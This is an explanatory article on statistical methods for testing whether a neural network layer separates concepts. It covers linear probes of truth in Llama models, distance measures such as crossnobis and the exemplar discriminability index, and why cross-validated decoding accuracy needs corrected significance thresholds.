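# Testing Whether a Neural Network Layer Separates Concepts: Cross-Validated Decoding and Pattern Distances

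## What it means to say that a layer separates two concepts

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and for a given input each unit produces one number, its activation. The activations of all the units in a layer form the activation pattern for that input. Researchers compare these patterns to find out what a network computes between input and output, and they often report that a layer "separates" two concepts, such as true and false statements or faces and houses. The word is used for several different claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others. Neuroscientists have had the same problem with brain recordings, which they have analysed with closely related tests since 2001.

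### One claim and its data

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. One of their results can fairly be summarized as "layer 12 separates true from false statements." Their inputs were short factual sentences on six topics, including cities, inventors and Spanish vocabulary, each labeled "true" or "false". A language model processes text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a pattern of numbers, called activations, for every token. Bao and colleagues kept only the pattern at the last token, because that is the only point where the network can draw on the whole sentence. Each pattern in this model has 4,096 activations, so the data for one layer form a table in which each row, or trial, contains one sentence's 4,096 activations and its label.

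For each layer, they then divided the variance between the two classes by the variance within them. The ratio peaked at layer 12, counting from zero. In the older Llama-2-7B, it stayed low at all layers for every topic except Spanish vocabulary. Bürger and colleagues had earlier used layer 12 of the sister model Llama-3-8B. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their classifier labelled 94% of unseen statements correctly at that layer.

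### The same thing with two units

Suppose the layer had two units instead of 4,096. The activations below are made up, but the sentences follow a template used in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023).

| Statement | Label | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | true | 6 | 3 |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | 4 | 1 |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | false | 4 | 5 |
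| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false | 2 | 3 |

Neither unit alone separates the true statements from the false ones, because each has the same value for a true and a false statement. Unit 1 is 4 for both Tokyo and Chicago, and unit 2 is 3 for both Toronto and Hanoi. But unit 1 minus unit 2 is 3 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, like this one, and compares it with a threshold. One simple way to choose the weights is to subtract one class mean from the other, which here gives (5, 2) − (3, 4) = (2, −2). Logistic regression, the more common choice, adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels.

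With thousands of units and a few hundred statements, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its score on the statements used for fitting means very little. Cross-validation fits the probe on one part of the data and scores it on another, in rotation. In the example, one fold holds Toronto and Chicago and the other holds Tokyo and Hanoi. A probe fitted on the Toronto–Chicago fold puts its threshold halfway between them, where unit 1 minus unit 2 equals 1. It classifies Tokyo, at 3, as true and Hanoi, at −1, as false, both correctly. Swapping the folds gives two more correct answers. Many papers report the AUC instead of the percentage correct. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, and its chance level is 0.5.

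Other tests need no probe and work from distances between patterns. The squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences unit by unit, so Toronto and Tokyo are 2² + 2² = 8 apart. A table of all such distances is a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM:

| | Toronto | Tokyo | Chicago | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Tokyo | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Chicago | 8 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
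| Hanoi | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Distances between the classes average 12, and distances within them average 8. The distances separate the classes less clearly than the probe's perfect score does, because the statement about Toronto is as close to the false statement about Chicago as to the true one about Tokyo.

Correlation distance gives another result for the same four patterns. It is one minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns, so it ranges from 0 for patterns of the same shape, through 1 for uncorrelated ones, to 2 for opposite ones. It ignores a pattern's overall level and size and depends only on its shape. With two units, that shape can only slope up or down, so the distance here is 0 within each class and 2 between classes. With three units, values in between are possible. For example, the patterns 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 have a correlation distance of 0.5. Whether the classes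 look half mixed or perfectly sorted therefore depends partly on the distance measure.

Mahalanobis distance takes the scatter of the patterns into account. Imagine many more statements around the two class means, with a variance of 1 in each unit and a covariance of 0.6 between the units, numbers borrowed from an exercise by Guo and Schütt, in *Representational geometry & noise*. When unit 1 is high for some statement, unit 2 then tends to be high as well. If δ is the difference between the means and Σ the covariance matrix, the squared distance is

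δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ.

For δ = (2, −2), the squared Mahalanobis distance is 20. If the means differed by (2, 2) instead, the squared Euclidean distance would still be 8, but the squared Mahalanobis distance would be only 5, because statements already vary widely in that direction. If the scatter is bell-shaped, the best linear probe classifies 99% of new statements correctly in the first case and 87% in the second. In Guo and Schütt's simulations over many pairs of stimuli, the distance that matched the actual noise predicted a classifier's accuracy better than one that did not. The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after whitening, which rescales the data so that the scatter has equal size in every direction.

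The correction also changes the weights of a good probe. Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference of means by Σ⁻¹, which turns it into Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier from 1936. Suppose the class means differ only in unit 1, by (2, 0). The corrected weights are (3.125, −1.875). Unit 2 gets a large weight although its mean is the same for both classes, because subtracting it cancels some of the shared scatter. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which units differ between the classes.

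### Where the tests came from

Brain imaging had mostly looked for regions that respond strongly to one kind of thing. In 2001 Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, looked at whole patterns instead. Six people viewed pictures from eight categories while a scanner measured blood oxygenation in small cubes of tissue. The researchers split each person's data into odd and even runs and checked whether the pattern for chairs in one half correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the other half than with the pattern for shoes. Over all pairs of categories, such comparisons were correct 96% of the time, and still 94% after the researchers left out the cubes that responded most to either category. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, proposed using RDMs to compare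 brains and models. Nobody can say which neuron corresponds to which unit of a model, but the brain and the model each yield a table of distances over the same stimuli, and these tables can be compared. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, credits Laakso and Cottrell with comparing the hidden units of networks in this way in 2000.

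Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes to deep learning in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Understanding Large Language Models* traces the method to pattern analysis of brain scans, but Alain and Bengio start from a puzzle in information theory. No layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, yet their probes were more accurate at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They argue that a network distils its input into a form that a linear classifier can use, and that this form can improve from layer to layer even as the amount of information falls. To illustrate, they print a photograph of a lion next to the same file as raw hexadecimal code, which contains all the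 same information but would not help a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

### Four claims in one word

"Layer 12 separates true from false" may mean that the layer's average activations differ between the two classes, that a linear probe predicts the labels of new inputs, that training created the difference, or that the network uses the difference to produce its output.

**The class means differ.** Two sets of sentences never have exactly the same average pattern, so the claim worth testing is about the populations the sentences come from. Tests that compare distances between classes with distances within classes address this claim, as do Haxby's correlations, but measurement noise inflates ordinary distances, and a test has to allow for that. Bao and colleagues' variance ratio describes the size of the difference without testing it. A real difference can be far too small to be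 useful for prediction, and a probe can sometimes predict above chance even when the means are identical. For example, suppose a single unit's values are normally distributed around 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 2 in one class and 1 in the other. A probe that assigns every value above 1 to the wider class is right 57% of the time.

**A linear probe predicts the labels of new inputs.** Cross-validated decoding measures this, and the result depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. Bao and colleagues fitted probes on 70% of their sentences about animal classes and reached an AUC of 1.0 on the other 30%, which had the same topic and form. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also tested probes on negated statements, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost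 perfect on unseen affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the same probes had an AUC near 0 in layers 4 to 10. An AUC near 0 means that the probes separated the two classes but reversed the labels, so they had probably picked up something like the association between a city and a country. The model was in transition at layer 12, where a direction that reverses under negation and a direction that does not each explained about a third of the variance related to truth. The claim that layer 12 separates true from false therefore holds for affirmative sentences but needs a qualification for others.

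A linear probe stands in for a reader that can only compute weighted sums, and that restriction matters. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several disciplines talk about representation, points out that whether information is in a usable format always depends on the reader. It compares this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone with the key.

High decoding accuracy doesn't show that training created the difference between two classes. Their inputs may already differ in words or pixels, and a layer with random weights preserves some of those differences. Testing whether training created the difference requires a second network for comparison. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and got AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, which in this case is good evidence that it did.

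Why training should produce such a thing is a separate matter, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, have an explanation: false statements keep company. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as independence would predict. They trained small networks on sequences of two subject–attribute pairs, in which both attributes were correct with probability ρ and otherwise both were random. A network that works out from the first pair whether the sequence is truthful can predict the second attribute better. With very many possible attributes the saving is

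H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which reaches its maximum of one bit at ρ = 0.5. The networks first memorised the individual facts, and a linear separation of true from false sequences emerged later. This is a toy model, so it shows one way in which the difference can arise, not that Llama's arose like this.

Saying that a layer separates two concepts can mean that the network uses the difference between them. Neither probes nor pattern distances can establish this, however good the statistics. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte count information as represented only if other brain regions use it, which purely observational methods cannot show. In a neural network, researchers can test for use by changing the activations. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved, on a scale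 where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. They fitted the probes on statements about cities in LLaMA-2-13B and tested the intervention on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

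Later work gives further evidence that a network may not use the information probes can decode from it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small networks trained on nested brackets. Probes could decode the depth of nesting, a distance between brackets, and the bracket at the top of the stack. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top bracket destroyed it. Poor decoding also doesn't prove that a layer is unused. In vision networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping some activations in middle layers changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

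### Null hypotheses, validity and power

A statistical test of any of these claims starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is no effect. For the class means, the null hypothesis is that the two populations of patterns have the same mean. For decoding, it is that the labels are unrelated to the patterns, so the expected AUC on new inputs is 0.5. For training, it is that the trained network separates the classes no better than random networks do, and for use, it is that the intervention leaves the output unchanged. The test then gives the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true.

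A test is valid if, when there is no effect, it gives a false positive no more often than its stated level, usually 5%. Its power is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Judging a test requires both, because a test that never gives a positive result is valid but has no power.

Suppose a researcher scores a finished probe on 20 new statements, half of them true, and declares an effect if it gets at least 15 right. Guessing gets 15 or more right 2.1% of the time, so the test is valid at the 5% level. A threshold of 14 would be too low, because guessing reaches it 5.8% of the time. If the probe's real accuracy is 70%, the test's power, or its chance of detecting the effect, is only 42%. With 100 statements, the threshold is 59 and the power rises above 99%. These figures assume that the researcher fitted the probe on other statements and that every test statement is an independent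 draw. Cross-validation breaks the first assumption because it uses each statement for fitting in one round and for scoring in another, and statements that share a template or a city can break the second.

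## Why noise inflates distances and how independent data halves correct it

A probe looks better than it is when researchers score it on the sentences they used to fit it. Squared distances between class means are inflated for a similar reason. Each one multiplies an estimated difference by itself, so it includes the square of the estimation error, and squared errors don't average out to zero.

### The size of the bias

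Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the true means of two classes, and δ = μ₁ − μ₂ the difference between them. A researcher who averages n₁ trials from the first class and n₂ from the second, and subtracts, gets δ + e, where e is the error that the scatter of the trials leaves behind. The squared length of this estimate is

|δ + e|² = |δ|² + 2 δ·e + |e|².

Over repeated samples the middle term averages zero, because e does. The last term is a sum of squares, one for each unit, and its average is the sum of the error variances. If Σ is the covariance matrix of single trials, its trace tr(Σ), the sum of its diagonal, is the total variance over all units, and averaging n independent trials divides that total by n. The expected squared distance is therefore

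|δ|² + tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) derives the bias for any noise distribution, not just a bell-shaped one. The derivation also covers noise that two conditions share, which partly cancels when their patterns are subtracted and makes the bias smaller.

Suppose a layer has 768 units, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, and whitening has given each unit a variance of 1 and removed the correlations between units. Suppose also that each class has 150 trials and that the two classes have the same true mean. Then tr(Σ) is 768, the expected squared distance between the sample means is 768 × (1/150 + 1/150) = 10.24, and the measured distance is about √10.24 = 3.2.

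*Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA* (Allefeld and Haynes, 2014) gives the accuracy of the best possible linear classifier as Φ(Δ/2), where Δ is the true Mahalanobis distance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true distance were 3.2, that accuracy would be nearly 95%. Here the true distance is zero, so even the best linear classifier can only guess. Repeating the experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the estimated squared distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.5 across samples, and nearly every repetition would give a distance between 3.0 and 3.4.

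Wider layers make this worse, because the bias grows in proportion to the number of units, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,536 units, the expected squared distance would be 20.48 even if the classes did not differ.

The bias often differs between pairs of classes, so it can change the ranking of distances as well as their size. Suppose a third class in the example has 30 trials instead of 150. Its expected squared distance from each of the others is 768 × (1/150 + 1/30) = 30.72, three times the distance between those two, so the rarest concept appears to lie furthest from everything else. Noise shared between conditions can also make the bias uneven. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues simulated four conditions with no signal, in which the noise of neighbouring conditions correlated at 0.15, and compared how well two groupings of the conditions fitted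 the distances. The grouping that put neighbours together fitted the plain distances better in about 77% of the data sets. With cross-validated distances, each grouping fitted better half the time.

### Multiplying two independent estimates

A researcher who knew Σ could calculate the bias and subtract it. Cross-validation gets the same result without knowing Σ. It estimates the difference twice, from separate trials, and multiplies the two estimates with each other. Half A gives δ + e_A, half B gives δ + e_B, and their product is

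(δ + e_A)·(δ + e_B) = |δ|² + δ·e_B + e_A·δ + e_A·e_B.

The two middle terms average zero as before. The last term now multiplies each unit's error in half A by its error in half B, instead of squaring a single error. If the halves are independent, the two errors are unrelated, so their products also average zero. The average estimate is then |δ|², however large the noise is and however unequal the numbers of trials are.

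The argument depends on the errors in the two halves being independent. If the errors have a cross-covariance matrix C, the expected product is |δ|² + tr(C), so the bias returns. Nili, Walther and colleagues (2020) point out in *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* that brain patterns recorded close together in time resemble each other because of measurement artefacts. Researchers therefore usually take the two halves from different scanner runs.

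The data can also be split into more than two parts. With M parts, the plain squared distance averages all M² products of the parts' differences, including the M products of a difference with itself. Those M products cause the bias, so the cross-validated distance drops them and averages the rest. This is the same as multiplying each part's difference by the average difference from all the other parts, then averaging the results.

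Whitening the patterns first turns the result into an estimate of the squared Mahalanobis distance, called crossnobis. In *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016), Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam write it as

d̂ = (1/MP) Σₘ δ̂ₘᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ̂₋ₘ,

where the first Σ is a sum over the parts, δ̂ₘ is the difference estimated from part m, and δ̂₋ₘ is the average difference from the other parts. P is the number of units, and dividing by it makes the distances comparable between regions of different sizes.

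In practice Σ⁻¹ is also estimated, and Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte describe crossnobis as unbiased only if the error covariance is correct. Errors in Σ⁻¹ are less serious than the bias from multiplying a noisy difference by itself, because when the true difference is zero, the expected product is still zero for any whitening matrix whose errors are independent of e_A and e_B. An imperfect matrix distorts only the size of real differences. Allefeld and Haynes show that, for normal noise, inverting a covariance matrix estimated with f degrees of freedom for p units inflates the distance on average by a factor of f/(f − p − 1). With 768 units and 1,600 degrees of freedom, that factor is 1.93, so a real squared distance would come out almost twice too large if the researcher did not divide by it.

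With 768 units and 300 trials, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual solution is shrinkage, which replaces the matrix with a weighted average of itself and its diagonal. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam recommend giving the diagonal a weight of about 0.4 for brain imaging. The resulting distance no longer estimates the exact Mahalanobis distance, but it still averages zero when the classes have the same mean.

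### Distances below zero

An ordinary squared distance cannot be negative, but a cross-validated distance can, because it is a product of two different vectors. If the first class is higher than the second on most units in half A but lower in half B, the cross-validated distance is negative. This should happen about half the time when there is no true difference. Swapping the two labels in one half reverses the sign of the product, and if the labels are meaningless, the reversed value was just as likely as the original. Because a mathematical distance is never negative, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) prefer the word "dissimilarity" in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*.

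In the example with 768 units and 75 trials per class in each half, the cross-validated squared distance, before division by P, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.74, so a value of −0.6 is unremarkable. Such a value is evidence that the difference is small or absent, and it does not need correcting.

Setting negative distance estimates to zero biases the average upward. In the example, it removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so the estimates would average 0.29 instead of 0. Averaging over many pairs of concepts doesn't remove this bias, because the negative errors are no longer there to cancel the positive ones.

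Taking the square root of the estimates can also bias them. Some researchers want distances in the original units and use a signed root, which gives −0.77 for an estimate of −0.6. The signed roots average zero when the true distance is zero, but they are biased otherwise because the root compresses large values more than small ones. If the true distance in the example is 1, they average about 0.87. Clipping before taking the root gives an average of 0.35 when the true distance is zero. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, a study of brain–machine interfaces, measures how fast a population's firing rates change and leaves its estimates in squared units to keep them unbiased.

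Clipping can make a measure look more reliable than it is. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) examined a cross-validated correlation distance that Guggenmos and colleagues proposed in 2018. The distance is calculated by dividing by covariances between the two halves of the data, which can be tiny or negative, so Guggenmos and colleagues clipped the results to the range from 0 to 2. In recordings of the brain's magnetic field, the clipped distances agreed well between sessions. But where the conditions differed most, many values agreed because they had been clipped to 2 in both sessions. Without clipping, the agreement dropped sharply.

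### How much the estimates vary

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam derive the covariance matrix V of all pairwise crossnobis distances between a set of conditions:

V = [ 4 (Δ ∘ Ξ)/M + 2 (Ξ ∘ Ξ)/(M(M − 1)) ] × tr(Σ_R Σ_R)/P².

The sign ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. V has one row and one column for each pair of conditions. Its diagonal holds the variances of the distance estimates, and its other entries hold their covariances. M is again the number of parts.

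The matrix **Δ** contains the products of the true pattern differences, divided by P, so its diagonal holds the true distances. The first term comes from multiplying true differences by noise. It makes estimates of large distances noisier than estimates of small ones, and it is zero when all the true distances are zero.

**Ξ** is the covariance matrix of the noise in the differences estimated within a single part of the data. For two classes with n trials each in that part, its diagonal entry is 2/n if whitening has set the variance of a single trial to 1. The second term comes from multiplying noise by noise and remains when there is no signal.

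**tr(Σ_R Σ_R)/P²** accounts for imperfect whitening. Σ_R is the covariance between units that remains after whitening. If whitening is perfect, Σ_R is the identity matrix, tr(Σ_R Σ_R) equals P, and the factor is 1/P. Any remaining correlation makes the factor larger. If every pair of the 768 units still correlates at 0.1, tr(Σ_R Σ_R) is about 6,659 instead of 768, and the factor is about 1/89. The layer then averages out noise only as well as 89 independent units would, and the standard deviation at zero distance is almost three times as large as with perfect whitening.

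The factor multiplies both terms only under the simplifying assumption that the true differences are spread over the units in the same way as the noise. In the 2020 paper's more general formula, the signal term is larger when the classes differ along a direction in which trials scatter widely. A test against zero doesn't need the assumption, because the signal term is zero under the null hypothesis.

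Cross-validation also increases the variance of the distance estimate. The second term of the formula has M(M − 1) in its denominator, whereas for plain distances it has M², so dropping the products of parts with themselves multiplies that term by M/(M − 1). This doubles the noise variance with two halves but raises it by only a ninth with ten parts.

Splitting the data into only two halves reduces the test's power. Suppose the classes in the example differ by a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which would let an ideal linear classifier label 69% of new trials correctly. By the normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level with two halves detects the difference only 39% of the time. Dividing the same 300 trials into ten parts raises that to 56%. If the researcher knew the noise variance exactly and subtracted the bias from the plain distance, the power would be about 60%, so ten parts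 recover most of the power lost with two halves.

Distance estimates that share a condition are not independent. The estimated differences between conditions 1 and 2 and between conditions 1 and 3 both contain the noise of condition 1, so they correlate at 0.5 if the noise is equal and independent across conditions. When there is no signal, the correlation between the two distance estimates is the square of this, or 0.25. A test that treats all the pairs in an RDM as independent observations will therefore overstate the evidence.

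Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam use V for a z-test, which divides a distance, or a weighted sum of distances, by its standard error. They tried it on 10,000 simulated brain-imaging experiments with ten finger movements and 375 measurement channels, using noise modelled on a real experiment. With no true differences, the test gave false positives 4.97% of the time at the 5% level and 1.22% at the 1% level. The slight excess at the 1% level fits another of their simulations, with only 30 channels, in which the upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's. When they compared two distances that were equal but above zero, calculating V as if both were zero raised the false-positive rate to 9%. Using the average of the two estimates in Δ brought it back to 5%.

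### Between minus within

Many studies test whether patterns for different stimuli lie further apart than patterns for the same stimulus, instead of computing crossnobis. The standard index for this is the exemplar discriminability index (EDI). Nili and colleagues define it using a table of distances, with a row for each stimulus as measured in one half of the data and a column for each stimulus as measured in the other half. Each diagonal entry is the distance between the two measurements of the same stimulus. The EDI is the average off-diagonal distance minus the average diagonal distance.

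It looks like a different method, but for squared Euclidean distances it isn't. Write aᵢ for the pattern of stimulus i in half A, bⱼ for the pattern of stimulus j in half B, and Dᵢⱼ for the squared distance between them. Then

Dᵢⱼ = |aᵢ|² + |bⱼ|² − 2 aᵢ·bⱼ.

In the sum Dᵢⱼ + Dⱼᵢ − Dᵢᵢ − Dⱼⱼ, each of the squared lengths |aᵢ|², |aⱼ|², |bᵢ|² and |bⱼ|² appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel, and half of what remains is

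(Dᵢⱼ + Dⱼᵢ − Dᵢᵢ − Dⱼⱼ)/2 = aᵢ·bᵢ + aⱼ·bⱼ − aᵢ·bⱼ − aⱼ·bᵢ = (aᵢ − aⱼ)·(bᵢ − bⱼ).

The right-hand side is the cross-validated distance between i and j. Caplette and Lippé prove the same identity. Averaging both sides over all pairs of stimuli turns the left-hand side into the EDI, because each diagonal entry appears in the same number of pairs. The EDI with squared Euclidean distances is therefore exactly the average cross-validated distance.

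We can check this with the four sentences about cities, using "true" and "false" in place of the stimuli. Half A contains Toronto at (6, 3) and Chicago at (4, 5), and half B contains Tokyo at (4, 1) and Hanoi at (2, 3). The difference between true and false is (2, −2) in both halves, so the dot product is 8. In the table of distances, the squared distances between sentences in different halves are 16 for both pairs with different labels and 8 for both pairs with the same label, which also gives (16 + 16 − 8 − 8)/2 = 8.

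For the same sentences, all the distances between classes averaged 12 and those within classes averaged 8, a difference of 4. That calculation also includes the distances between classes inside each half, as Caplette and Lippé recommend. If all the errors are independent, including them keeps the estimate unbiased and, when there is no signal, reduces its variance by a quarter. The errors here are not independent, because Toronto and Chicago both lie (1, 1) away from their class means, and Tokyo and Hanoi both lie (−1, −1) away from theirs. An error shared by both patterns in a half makes them look too similar, so the extra distances lower the estimate. Caplette and Lippé therefore restrict the method to random partitions.

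The same reasoning works with single trials in place of halves. The average squared distance between trials of different classes is |δ|² + tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₂), where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the two classes. The average squared distance between two different trials of the same class is 2 tr(Σ₁) or 2 tr(Σ₂). If the trials are independent, subtracting the mean of the two within-class averages from the between-class average leaves |δ|².

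All of this depends on squaring the distances. Nili and colleagues warn that the EDI, unlike cross-validated distances, reacts to differences in variance between stimuli that have the same mean. In their example, one stimulus always gives the same pattern and the other varies with a variance of 1. The typical unsquared distance between the two is 1, and the unsquared distances between repeats are 0 and √2, so the EDI is 1 − (0 + √2)/2 ≈ 0.29. The squared distances are 1, 0 and 2, which give an index of 1 − (0 + 2)/2 = 0. The warning is therefore right for the unsquared EDI, where the lengths no longer cancel, but wrong for the squared one.

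Nili and colleagues also use the linear discriminant t value, or LD-t. It starts from the weights of Fisher's linear discriminant, w = Σ̂⁻¹(aᵢ − aⱼ), estimated in half A. The researcher projects the trials of half B onto these weights, which turns each of them into a single number, and computes an ordinary t value for the difference between the two classes:

LD-t = wᵀ(bᵢ − bⱼ) / standard error of wᵀ(bᵢ − bⱼ).

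The numerator of the LD-t is the crossnobis distance before division by P, also known as the linear discriminant contrast. Guo and Schütt explain that when half B contains one pattern from each class and the data are centred on their mean, the discriminant classifies both patterns correctly if and only if the numerator is positive. Dividing the numerator by its standard error gives a measure of the evidence for a difference rather than its size, so the LD-t of a real difference keeps growing as trials accumulate, while the crossnobis distance settles at the true value. Because w is chosen without using half B, the LD-t follows a t distribution around zero when there is no difference and the noise is independent and normal.

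### Correlations across halves

Studies that use the EDI mostly compute it from correlation distances. Haxby and colleagues' comparisons of odd and even runs rest on the same correlations. For two classes the index is

(rᵢᵢ + rⱼⱼ − rᵢⱼ − rⱼᵢ)/2,

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between aᵢ and bⱼ. To see what it measures, subtract from each pattern its own mean over the units and rescale the pattern to length 1. The correlation between two such patterns is simply their product, and their squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2r, twice the correlation distance. The identity then applies to the rescaled patterns a′ and b′, and the index equals

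½ (a′ᵢ − a′ⱼ)·(b′ᵢ − b′ⱼ).

The split-half correlation index is already a cross-validated distance because it multiplies a difference measured in one half of the data by the same difference measured in the other, so no measurement error is squared.

| Index | What it multiplies across halves | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| EDI, squared Euclidean | raw pattern differences | none |
| Split-half correlation | differences of centred, unit-length patterns | each pattern by its own length |
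| Crossnobis | whitened pattern differences | all patterns by the noise covariance |
| LD-t | whitened pattern differences | as crossnobis, then by the standard error |

Unlike crossnobis, correlation doesn't give less weight to noisy directions, and it misses a class that differs only by activating every unit more strongly. It also divides by the length of the noisy patterns, which noise increases, so the index shrinks. If the estimates of each class correlate at ρ across the halves, and the true patterns of the two classes correlate at r, the index comes out near ρ(1 − r) instead of 1 − r. For r = 0.5, it is 0.45 if ρ is 0.9, but only 0.05 if ρ is 0.1. Caplette and Lippé therefore advise averaging the trials within each half before correlating. Averaging 75 trials raises a ρ of 0.1 to 0.89, whereas averaging many correlations between single trials doesn't reduce the shrinkage.

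Unequal noise can also push the index above zero when the classes have the same mean pattern. If one class has 150 trials and another has 17, their within-class correlations across halves might be 0.9 and 0.5. The correlation between the classes is then near √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67, below the within-class average of 0.7, and the index is about 0.03. Nili and colleagues' warning about variance does apply here, so equal numbers of trials are a sensible precaution.

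A correlation distance between two class averages from the same data set lacks this protection. If the classes share one true pattern and ρ is 0.9, their averages correlate at about 0.9, so the distance is about 0.1 even though the classes don't differ. If the data contain only noise, the distance is near 1. Caplette and Lippé describe the effect in brain recordings over time. Raw correlation distances start near 1 before a picture appears and fall once the brain responds to it, which is also when the differences between pictures emerge.

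## Why above-chance decoding accuracy is harder to test than it looks

In a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level, 59 correct answers out of 100 are enough to be significant, because guessing reaches that score only 4.4% of the time. The test assumes that the trials are independent and that the probe was fitted on other data.

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) recommended such thresholds for decoding brain signals because some studies had compared accuracies from small data sets with a flat 50%. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of speech decoding from electrical brain recordings, uses their formula and gets a threshold of 58.75% for 80 trials, or 47 correct. Accuracy has to exceed this threshold, because guessing gets 47 or more right 7.3% of the time and 48 or more 4.6% of the time. According to *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, Combrisson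 and Jerbi's method needs at least 100 trials to agree with permutation tests, which compare the real accuracy with accuracies from shuffled labels. But having enough trials doesn't make cross-validated scores independent.

### Scores that rise and fall together

The problem is clearest in the smallest possible case, where each half of a data set contains one averaged pattern per class and the researcher centres each half on its own mean. Like the linear discriminant earlier, a difference-of-means probe fitted on half A then gets both patterns in half B right or both wrong, depending on the sign of δ_A·δ_B. Fitting on half B and testing on half A gives the same result because the product is the same. If the classes don't differ, the score is 4 out of 4 half the time and 0 out of 4 otherwise, whereas four independent guesses would all be right only 1 time in 16.

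With more trials the dependence is weaker, but it doesn't go away. Take N trials of pure noise over many units, in folds with equal numbers from each class. A difference-of-means probe in effect multiplies a test pattern by every training pattern and adds up the products, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. The product of trials i and j helps to classify i when j is in the training set, and j when i is. So if two noise patterns with the same label happen to be alike, each helps the probe to classify the other correctly. With n training trials per fold, the scores of two trials in different folds correlate at only about 2/(πn). But each trial has n such partners, and the variance of the number correct comes to

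(N/4)(1 + 2/π).

On pure noise, the variance of the number of correct cross-validated predictions is 1.64 times the binomial variance, whatever the number of folds. For 100 trials, the standard deviation is 6.4 instead of 5, and pure noise reaches 59 correct about 9% of the time. The significance threshold should be 61 or 62 correct.

In *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) give evidence that cross-validated accuracy does not follow a binomial distribution. They simulated 17 people, each contributing one value per condition from a single measurement channel, and tested a classifier on each person after fitting it to the other 16. With no effect present, at least 23 of the 34 classifications were right 5.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for independent guesses. They cite Noirhomme and colleagues (2014) and Jamalabadi and colleagues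 (2016) as further evidence.

Estimating the variance from the data would be the obvious solution, but Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator is unbiased for every distribution. If each fold has m trials, the variance of the average score is

σ²/N + (m − 1)ω/N + (N − m)γ/N,

where σ² is the variance of a single trial's score, ω the covariance of two scores in the same fold, and γ the covariance of two scores in different folds. In the noise example ω is zero and γ supplies all the extra variance. A researcher has only one set of scores, and when γ makes all of them rise together, the result looks just like a better probe. In the conference version of 2003, Bengio and Grandvalet warn that naive estimators may grossly underestimate the variance.

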